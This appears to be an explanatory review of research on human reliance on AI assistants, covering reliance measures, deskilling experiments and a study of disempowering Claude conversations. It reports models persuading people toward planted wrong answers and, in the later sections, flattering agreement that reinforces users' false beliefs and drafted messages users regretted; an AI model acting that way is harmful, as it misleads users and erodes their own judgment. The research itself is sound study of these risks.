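Relative self-reliance can only be calculated from the assistant's mistakes, and these become rarer as models improve. Ruth's assistant was wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and her first answer was right in half of those. If the assistant were wrong in only one case in 100, she would need about 2,000 decisions to produce ten cases in which her first answer was right and the assistant was wrong. At 20 decisions a week, that would take nearly two years, and the margin of error would still be about 30 percentage points either way. A better model also tends to fail on harder questions, which Ruth is less likely to answer correctly.

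Researchers therefore arrange for people to see more mistakes than they normally would. The mildest way is to select mistakes the AI really made. The program in the hotel experiment judged 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that half of the verdicts each participant saw were wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, used eight claims chosen to balance right and wrong AI verdicts. Participants used the right verdicts 73 per cent of the time and the wrong ones 36 per cent.

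When researchers select an assistant's real mistakes for a test, participants see mistakes more often than they would in normal use. In the hotel experiment, the program's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, below the participants' own, so ignoring it would have been reasonable. Someone who has found an assistant right 99 times in a row has much less reason to look for an error in its next answer. Tests with many mistakes may therefore make people seem more vigilant than they are in daily life.

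A more drastic method is to plant errors. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability and similar topics, some of which were false. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with it and learned the right answer after each one. With some students, it argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations, yet it still persuaded them 61 per cent of the time in the fifth. About 40 per cent might have switched by chance, because they had been unsure about this last question, but 61 per cent is well above that.

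Natural errors could hardly have provided this evidence, since no current assistant gets five such questions wrong in a row. The experiment also shows how much feedback matters. When participants never learned the right answers, they followed an always-wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and an always-right one 38 per cent. Ruth will learn that a tax deadline was wrong when the fine arrives, but she will never get such clear feedback on much of the assistant's other advice.

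Planting errors in the advice means deceiving people. Jones and colleagues told the students in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and warned them in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct. Afterwards, they told the students that the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for set positions, and gave them the right answer to every question.

These precautions suit a single session about physics puzzles better than six months of real decisions. A researcher could not responsibly give Ruth a false tax deadline, because she might act on it before anyone corrected it. Planted errors would also damage her trust in the assistant, which the study may be trying to measure. It is safer to plant errors only in invented test cases, though Ruth may read these more carefully than she reads an ordinary answer on a busy morning.

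### The first answer changes the second

Asking for a first answer makes people think before they see the advice, which they may not do outside a study. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce overreliance. It can also anchor people to their first answer, which may be why the study's participants accepted so little good advice. The procedure therefore measures how people use an assistant after they have committed to an answer, but many users ask the assistant before forming a view.

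Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the same answer. The standard procedure usually presents only a verdict, so it may understate how far people follow a chatbot.

One alternative is to show the advice together with the question and compare the answers with those of people who had no assistant. If 60 per cent of unaided people choose the right contract but only 45 per cent of those who see wrong advice do, the advice misled about 15 in 100. This comparison measures the effect on the group but can't identify who changed their minds. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest using a statistical model to predict each person's first answer from the answers of people who worked without AI.

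In a long study, asking participants for their own answer first could change the habit being measured. If Ruth had to write down her own view before every question for six months, she would get a lot of practice at forming one. A researcher could limit this by asking only on a small random sample of occasions.

Her first answers may also change because she gradually absorbs the assistant's way of thinking, including its mistakes. She would then agree with it more often before seeing its advice, so she would switch answers less often even though its influence on her had grown. Both measures of appropriate reliance leave out cases of initial agreement, so they would not capture this. Researchers would also need to track how often her first answers match the assistant's and how often they are right.

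Even where no answer is correct, researchers can measure how often people change their decision after talking to an assistant. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no correct answer. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to approve or reject a fictional flood protection budget that experts had recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' reasoning. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it went on to approve it. This shows that the assistant influenced people, but not whether it led them to worse decisions.

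### Questionnaires about reliance

Some work has no separate decisions to count. A student who writes an essay with a chatbot may take an outline from it, reject a paragraph and argue with it about another point. Researchers have therefore written questionnaires about how people work with AI.

Hou and others published a scheme in 2025 for classifying how people use an assistant in problem-solving tasks. It distinguishes reflective use (such as revising prompts and reading the output critically), cautious use (such as reacting to errors), thoughtless use (such as adopting output with few changes) and collaborative use. They tested it on undergraduates at a single Asian university.

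Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, present a 20-item scale called the GenAI-RTS. It covers four types of reliance:

- strategic: using AI deliberately and evaluating what it produces
- instrumental: handing over surface tasks while doing the main thinking oneself
- dependent: handing over most of the work, including ideas and arguments
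- dialogic: developing ideas in conversation with the AI

In a survey of 382 American undergraduates, strategic reliance split into two factors, deliberate use and critical evaluation. The resulting five-factor model fits only moderately well (CFI 0.92, RMSEA 0.08), though a method better suited to rating scales gave a CFI of 0.98. The scale worked equally well for men and women and for students in science and other subjects, which is useful for comparing groups but doesn't show that a student's scores mean the same thing at different times.

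It is also unclear how well the scores match what students do. Hossain and Nawmi also interviewed 14 students, but interviews, like the survey, rely on self-report. A stronger test would compare the scores with chat records and successive drafts. For example, a student who reports evaluating AI text critically should delete or correct more of it.

Self-reports have sometimes missed differences that appeared in records of people's behaviour. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could click to open two documents of evidence for each claim. Those who got no explanation of the AI's verdict opened both documents 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Yet the three groups reported using the evidence about equally often, in 68, 65 and 71 per cent of decisions. Participants may have opened documents without using them, but self-reports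 alone would not have shown the large difference in checking. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* also underestimated how often they turned to AI.

### Do trust scores predict what people do?

Many studies measure only what people say they would do. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), for example, showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan and asked whether they would use the technician again. They correctly call this an intention, distinct from trust and behaviour, but other researchers label their measures less carefully.

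*Show me the evidence* reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust scores from a questionnaire and how often they used the AI's verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports this result with the same figures, but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". A reader of the second paper could easily think that a measure of reliance, not trust, predicted how often participants used the verdict.

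The overall correlation of 0.425 is also doubtful. *Show me the evidence* reports correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within its three groups. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ greatly in their average trust and reliance, and these groups barely did. Even without the minus signs, all three would be smaller than 0.425, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

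Other experiments, including the one on health advice by Kopka and colleagues, suggest a weaker link. Yazan and colleagues found that trust in the assistant's competence predicted the decision to follow it, with a standardised effect of about 0.21, but emotional trust (feeling comfortable with the assistant) did not. People who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more.

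The hotel experiment is the most useful here because it separates good reliance from bad. Participants with higher trust took more of the good advice, but they also gave in to bad advice more often. Schemmer and colleagues report tiny standardised effects of 0.06 and −0.05, but effects that small would be very hard to detect among 199 people, and the paper's test statistics fit effects of about 0.2 better. Either way, high trust made people more willing to follow the program but no better at judging when to follow it.

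People can also follow an assistant they don't trust. After five conversations with the always-wrong assistant, students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, and said that it was often wrong. Yet 61 per cent of them had just followed it. Each question had only two options, so they could have done better by choosing the one it did not recommend. Many may have recognised its poor record but found its latest argument convincing, particularly as they had little confidence in their own answer.

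In all of these studies, as in the one on health advice, people reported their trust after making their choices, so the correlations may overstate how well trust predicts reliance. To find out whether Ruth's trust affects her later reliance, a researcher would have to record her trust in January and then observe in June how she responds to both right and wrong advice.

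## Can people still decide well when the assistant is taken away?

The assistant's advice raised Ruth's score on 100 contract choices from 60 to 78. That gain doesn't show whether months of using the assistant have changed her own ability, because it might have been just as large on her first day. To find out, a researcher has to compare her unaided score with the score she would have had without those months of help, usually estimated by testing similar people who had no assistant.

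### How a removal test works

A removal test starts by measuring what participants can do without AI. Researchers then randomly choose who gets an assistant for a period of practice or work. Afterwards, everyone answers new questions without AI, once immediately and again after a delay. The delayed test matters because some effects, such as annoyance at losing the tool, are temporary.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a detailed version for people who use AI to check claims, with the delayed test after 7 to 14 days. The protocol separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

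transfer effect = later unaided score after using AI − later unaided score after another activity

removal cost = current score with the tool − current score without it

Only the transfer effect shows whether past use has changed what people can do, so Ruth's removal cost of about 18 points isn't evidence that she has lost any ability.

The transfer effect depends on what the comparison group did. Trattner gives an invented example in which people score 70 per cent on a later test after practising with AI, 70 per cent after practising alone, and 60 per cent after an unrelated activity. The AI users' scores fall 20 points when the tool is switched off, but they have learned as much as the people who practised alone, and they score 10 points higher than the people who did the unrelated activity. A researcher who saw only the 20-point drop would miss this.

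Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a similar quantity for decisions, called the skilling effect. It compares the results people get after losing an algorithm's help with the results they would get if they had never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

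It is hard to keep participants from using AI during a test. In a pilot study reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 per cent of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Secret AI use in the comparison group tends to hide any difference between the groups.

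### What a lower score can mean

Testing people at the start of a study can separate lost skill from skill never acquired, provided that the first and later tests are equally difficult. Suppose that in June people who have used an assistant get 60 per cent right without it, and people who have not used one get 70 per cent. If both groups scored 70 per cent in January, the users have probably lost some skill. If they scored 50 per cent, both groups have improved, but the users have learned less. *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses "deskilling" only for the atrophy of a skill that a person previously had, so the term would fit only the first case.

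The users may also have the skill but try less hard. A researcher can record how often people skip questions and how long they keep trying. The researcher can also pay a randomly chosen half of each group for correct answers. If the gap between the groups is much smaller among the people who were paid, effort explains much of the gap.

Finally, removing the assistant may itself disrupt people's work, because they have to change how they work in the middle of a task. To guard against this, researchers can also take something away from the comparison group, or test again a week later, when the surprise should have worn off but any lack of skill would remain.

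### Experiments in which people did worse

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 US adults for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and those who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution.

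The second experiment used fractions again with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results on the three final problems.

| | Fractions (305 people) | Fractions, improved design (585) | Reading (168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved after losing AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Effect size d | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
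| Skipped after losing AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying answers. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the comparison group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more weak participants among the AI users. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a short test before anyone had AI, and the effect was less than half as large.

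The second experiment also addressed the disruption of losing the assistant. The comparison group had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant. Both groups therefore saw a similar change on the screen, but losing a list of old solutions is much less annoying than losing a tool that does the work. Only a delayed test could rule out disruption, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately.

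Lower effort seems to explain part of the gap. Of the problems they attempted, people who had lost the AI solved about 71, 79 and 83 per cent in the three experiments, while the others solved about 83, 83 and 90 per cent. Leaving out skipped problems therefore reduces the gaps from 17, 6 and 13 percentage points to about 12, 4 and 7. This correction is rough, because people probably skip the problems they find hardest and can also make a half-hearted attempt without skipping. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so they had little reason to persist.

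Adults are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so the rest of the gap probably reflects practice that the AI users missed. How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the comparison group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

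To study a skill that participants didn't have yet, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library in at most 35 minutes. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards (d = 0.74). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors themselves.

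Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent in the three patterns where people relied on AI to write or repair the code, and from 65 to 86 per cent in the three where people asked for explanations or worked on their own understanding. The highest average came from two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked. Each pattern included only two to seven people, so these averages are suggestive at best.

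*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the school experiment that Maier and colleagues cite as evidence of unnoticed decline. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and a third without AI.

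KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the test afterwards. Students with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and scored about the same on the test as students without AI. The 17 per cent difference is smaller than it sounds, with an effect size of −0.19, or about 5 points on a test marked out of 100.

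The tutor version prevented the harm, but the trial can't show exactly why, because the tutor both withheld answers and gave hints that teachers had designed. Its students' practice scores were also a very poor guide to what they had learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports the same problem with logic puzzles, where predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they did later without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board game in which players who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Good results with an assistant are therefore not evidence that the user could manage alone.

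Most of these experiments tested people within minutes or hours, but *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students' retention both immediately and later. Students who had used AI scored lower overall, and at the later test 41 per cent of them couldn't recall any line of the code, compared with 4 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference did not disappear quickly, though recalling a line measures memory of the work more than programming skill.

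### When practice with AI helps

Other experiments found that people who had practised with AI later did better without it than people who had not. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead.

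Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody seems to have broken the rules a week later, but the gain measured then is less certain (p = 0.068), as is a similar advantage in essays the students then wrote without AI (p = 0.083).

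The students had the same amount of time with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, asking the AI for an answer replaced the practice that would have helped on the test. A few students in the college experiment similarly had the AI write their essay. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. This group had only about half a dozen students, though.

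Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering learners towards explanations and their own work raised later unaided scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. How people use an assistant therefore seems to affect what they learn, and the pattern isn't just due to better students choosing better habits.

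Some of the trials that Contractor and Reyes list show gains over having no AI, although Maier and colleagues write that earlier tools that withhold answers have prevented losses but have not yet been shown to produce such gains. In one of the trials, with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, classes that used an AI system with guided lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations over classes with ordinary teaching.

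Across 14 trials, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is good evidence against the claim that AI use generally harms learning. But they included only trials with students, so they left out the negative results of Liu and colleagues and of Shen and Tamkin, and many of the trials tested special teaching tools or supervised lessons. We can therefore infer little from this average about an adult who asks a general assistant for answers all day.

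Some experiments with other groups are also encouraging. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had diagnosed 15 possible cancer cases with AI then diagnosed 87.7 per cent of new cases correctly without it, compared with 77.8 per cent for people who had never had AI. Even a reduced version of the AI, which only highlighted suspicious nodules and estimated the chance of cancer, raised later accuracy to 82.4 per cent. The AI may have helped by providing labelled examples, which are useful for learning to recognise something by sight.

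*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that less educated adults did modestly better without AI after using it for a task, while more educated adults showed no detectable change. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz describes a trial in which law students who used AI early in their work later did better when working without it.

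### Can experienced people lose a skill?

The experiments above lasted only minutes or weeks, which is too short to show people losing a long-held skill. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and others (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several clinics introduced an AI tool that helps spot these growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

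HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this 6-point fall. Treating the 795 earlier and 648 later examinations as independent produces almost exactly the same range. But only 19 doctors took part, and if some changed much more than others, the true uncertainty is larger.

The study also has no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed at the clinics could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. About half of the later examinations used AI, and if doctors tended to use it on patients who seemed likely to have growths, there would be fewer growths left to find in the unaided examinations,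 however skilled the doctors were.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Some related measures, including the number of adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas. The study can't show that AI caused experienced doctors to lose skill, but it is a good reason to run a randomised test with them.

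### From fractions to family decisions

Questions about fractions and software are already defined when people receive them. When Ruth decides whether her mother should move in, she has to work out what the options are, which facts matter and what she cares about. We might learn something from an experiment on fractions about how well people compare loans, but much less about whether they can think through a family conflict.

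The findings on effort may apply more widely than those on particular skills. Someone used to instant answers might give up sooner when comparing pension plans or reading about a medicine's side effects. But people usually care more about their own health than about a fraction problem from a stranger, so they may persist longer.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to everyday judgement in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, which tested whether people could tell real news from fake. Conversations with AI improved people's judgements by 21 per cent at the time, but their unaided performance on new items fell by 15.3 per cent over the following weeks. As Trattner notes, the study had no group without AI over the same period, so people may have done worse for other reasons, such as boredom.

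None of these experiments tested how well people make decisions about their own money, health or relationships. A test of this kind could give Ruth a folder about an invented case, such as where an aunt should live after a fall, and an hour to reach a decision without AI. It could score at least four things:

- **Options considered.** Raters who don't know whether Ruth has used an assistant count the workable options she found beyond those in the folder. A longer list isn't always better, but someone who considers only the first option may miss a better one.
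- **Facts checked.** The folder contains some false claims that affect the decision, such as a care subsidy that ended last year. Ruth gets credit for finding them. Counting the web pages she opened would be easier, but Trattner warns that opening a source doesn't show that a person understood it.
- **Consistency with stated values.** Before seeing the folder, Ruth says what matters most to her in such cases, and the researcher compares her choice with this.
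- **Later regret.** This applies only to real decisions, so Ruth would also have to make some without the assistant, such as which oven to buy, and say months later how she feels about them. Luck should average out between large groups that chance has put together.

A researcher can measure consistency with values by scoring each option against Ruth's concerns. Suppose Ruth divides 10 points between three concerns, giving 5 to the aunt's independence, 3 to her own time and 2 to cost. Independent raters then judge, from 0 to 10, how well each option serves each concern. The researcher multiplies each rating by the points Ruth gave that concern and adds up the results for each option.

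| Option | Independence (5) | Ruth's time (3) | Cost (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer visits the aunt at home | 8 | 6 | 4 | 66 |
| Aunt moves in with Ruth | 4 | 2 | 8 | 42 |
| Sheltered flat | 7 | 9 | 3 | 68 |

The researcher can then calculate

consistency = total for the chosen option / highest total

If Ruth chooses the carer, her score is 66/68, or 0.97, and she has chosen about as well as she could by her own standards. If she has the aunt move in, her score is 42/68, or 0.62. The lower score may mean that she overlooked what she cared about, or that the three concerns left something out, such as enjoying her aunt's company. The researcher should ask for her reasons before treating a low score as a bad decision.

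A single total score would be misleading, because an assistant might teach Ruth to consider more options while making her less inclined to check facts, and the two changes could cancel out. Like any questionnaire, the test would also need validation, including a check that people who do well on the invented cases regret fewer of their real decisions.

### Is it fair to take the tool away?

Many people object that testing users without an assistant is artificial because they will nearly always have one. An optician can measure how badly drivers see without glasses, but drivers are allowed to wear them for the driving test. By the same reasoning, researchers should judge the decisions users make with the assistant.

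Liu and colleagues mention a similar objection about calculators. They reply that people need to master fractions before they can learn algebra or more advanced reasoning. This is a good reason to test children without AI, but it applies less to adults, who may not plan to learn algebra.

A better reply is that an assistant, unlike glasses, makes claims that can be wrong, and its user has to notice when they are. Bastani and colleagues give this as a reason to care about learning, and Shen and Tamkin make the same argument about programmers who supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying because the AI group fell furthest behind the others in finding errors in code. If Ruth can no longer compare two contracts herself, she will struggle to notice when the assistant has compared them wrongly.

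Researchers could instead test how well people check advice by leaving the assistant in place and planting errors in its answers. This would be more realistic than an unaided test, but real mistakes are rare and planted ones can make people unusually alert, whereas every question in an unaided test provides some information about ability. However, an unaided score can overstate how well someone checks advice in practice, because a person who could find an error may not look for one.

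Ruth could also ask another assistant to check the first. This may catch many slips, but she has to decide which is right if the two disagree, and if they share a mistaken assumption, their agreement will give her false confidence. Neither assistant can decide how much her mother's independence should matter to her.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that would combine the two kinds of test. Researchers would measure teams' expertise, then give them an automated checking tool in random order. They would plant errors in the teams' work and later remove the tool to see how many errors people could find without it. The paper argues that a better tool should harm unaided checking only if it reduces practice so much that people lose skills faster than they build them.

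The need to check advice is a good reason to test whether Ruth can read a contract, but not whether she can do long division by hand. A sensible test would let her use a calculator, search the web or phone a friend, as she could if the assistant were unavailable. Her score matters even if the assistant never makes a mistake, at least to people who count having no fallback as a loss in itself.

How much warning Ruth gets should depend on the kind of loss being studied. Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without notice, which resembles a service failure. If the worry is that the provider might double its price, Ruth would have weeks to adjust, so a researcher should also measure how long she takes to regain her earlier level. A skill she can recover in two days is a much smaller loss than one she would have to relearn from the beginning.

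## What can conversation records and tests of the models show?

Conversation records show what people ask an assistant for in everyday life, whereas an unaided test shows how well they handle an invented case. Sharma and colleagues used such records to look for situational disempowerment among Claude users, meaning inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not the person's own, or actions that don't fit their values. Other researchers test how the assistants behave, usually with simulated users.

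### Rating private conversations

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on anyone's autonomy, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

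A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards, so the scales measure the *potential* for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about the illness. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient loses nothing if the doctor acts in their interest.

Three of the scales measure this potential:

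- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could give the user false beliefs. In a mild case it fails to correct a wrong statistic, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the assistant judge what is right or wrong. In a mild case they occasionally ask its opinion, and in a severe one they trust only its ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a mild case they ask "should I send this now?", and in a severe one they outsource many decisions in several areas of life.

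The other four scales cover "amplifying factors", which Sharma and colleagues expected to make disempowerment more likely. These are treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it in daily life, and being vulnerable, for example during an acute crisis.

Some of the rating rules are debatable. Suppose Ruth asks whether an employee is really ill, and the assistant says he is definitely pretending. Under the rules, this counts as potential reality distortion even if he is pretending, because the assistant could not have known. "He might be pretending" would be acceptable.

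### How common are the worrying conversations?

Severe cases are rare. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
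| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the assistant as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates differ greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. The overall figures are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code, and they understate the risk in conversations about personal relationships.

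Conversations with more severe amplifying factors generally had more potential for disempowerment. The summaries suggest that users mostly requested the responses they received. They asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and accepted the answer with little resistance. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Reality distortion most often occurred through flattering agreement with users' existing beliefs, and in most groups of such conversations the problem grew as the conversation went on.

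Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this potential had led to actual disempowerment. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of these users kept it. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then came back upset, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

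These signs counted only if they appeared in the same conversation as the advice. The study would miss a user who regretted a message a week later and told only her sister, so Sharma and colleagues suggest that the true rates are higher. That is plausible, but it assumes that the cases they found are real, and they had only a handful of clear examples to check this part of the method against.

### How far can one trust the figures?

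To check the severity ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as this person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would come within one level whenever the person had not chosen "severe". With only one human rater, the check also doesn't measure whether people would agree with each other.

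Even a small error rate matters when the cases being counted are rare. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for reality distortion, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the roughly 1,140 conversations behind the figure of 1 in 1,300. A check on 50 conversations could not rule out such an error rate. The screening step also misses cases. In a separate check, it discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full method rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not precise. The large differences between topics are probably more reliable than any single figure.

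The figures also count conversations, not people. Suppose 1,000 people each have three conversations a day for six months, or about 540,000 in total. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 415 of these conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. If they occurred at random, about a third of the users would have at least one. If each affected user had 100, only about four people would be affected. The study doesn't link each person's conversations over time, so its figures can't be used to distinguish a small risk for many users from a serious problem for a few, or to determine whether anyone became more or less able to make decisions.

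Another concern is that the developer studied its own product. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and a Claude model judged the conversations of other Claude models. It might be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. However, the results are unflattering to the company, and the paper by Sharma and colleagues appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They also published their rating instructions, so outsiders can repeat the method on other assistants, but they can't check the original conversations.

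### Did the problem grow during 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

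A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private matters.

A less alarming possibility is that users changed which conversations they rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are worrying personal ones and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the worrying share rises from 5 per cent to 6.7 per cent, even though no conversation has got worse. Rated conversations do differ from ordinary ones. The screening model kept about 22 per cent of a sample of 5,000 rated conversations, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of change among the explanations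 they can't rule out, so the trend is a reason to keep monitoring but doesn't prove that assistants became more disempowering.

### Why a thumbs up is a poor guide

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true for all three kinds of distortion.

When users seemed to have acted on the assistant's output, ratings were below average for conversations with signs of action or value judgment distortion, but still above average for those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Anthropic presents this as a contrast between how people feel in the moment and how they feel later. But the low ratings are partly circular, because the method often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally rate the conversation badly. The result for value judgments is especially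 doubtful, because Sharma and colleagues could not find a clear example to test the value judgment classifier on.

The result for false beliefs is more informative. Someone who has come to believe falsely that her neighbours are spying on her may be grateful to the assistant that "opened her eyes", and her rating can't reflect an error she hasn't noticed.

This also matters for training, because developers often use people's choices between answers to build a preference model, which predicts what people will like, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented conversations that invited a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each, and the researchers picked the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the preference model did not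 clearly worsen the problem, as raw ratings might have, but it did not correct it either.

Some of Sharma and colleagues' examples also raise doubts about what counts as disempowering. In one, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both answers advise keeping it off, but one tells the parent exactly what to do and say, while the other adds "you know your kid and your situation best". The researchers classed the exact instructions as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored them higher. Yet the parent seems to lose nothing by following them. The researchers concede that their grader sometimes rated identical advice differently only because one answer included a phrase like "you know your kid and your situation best".

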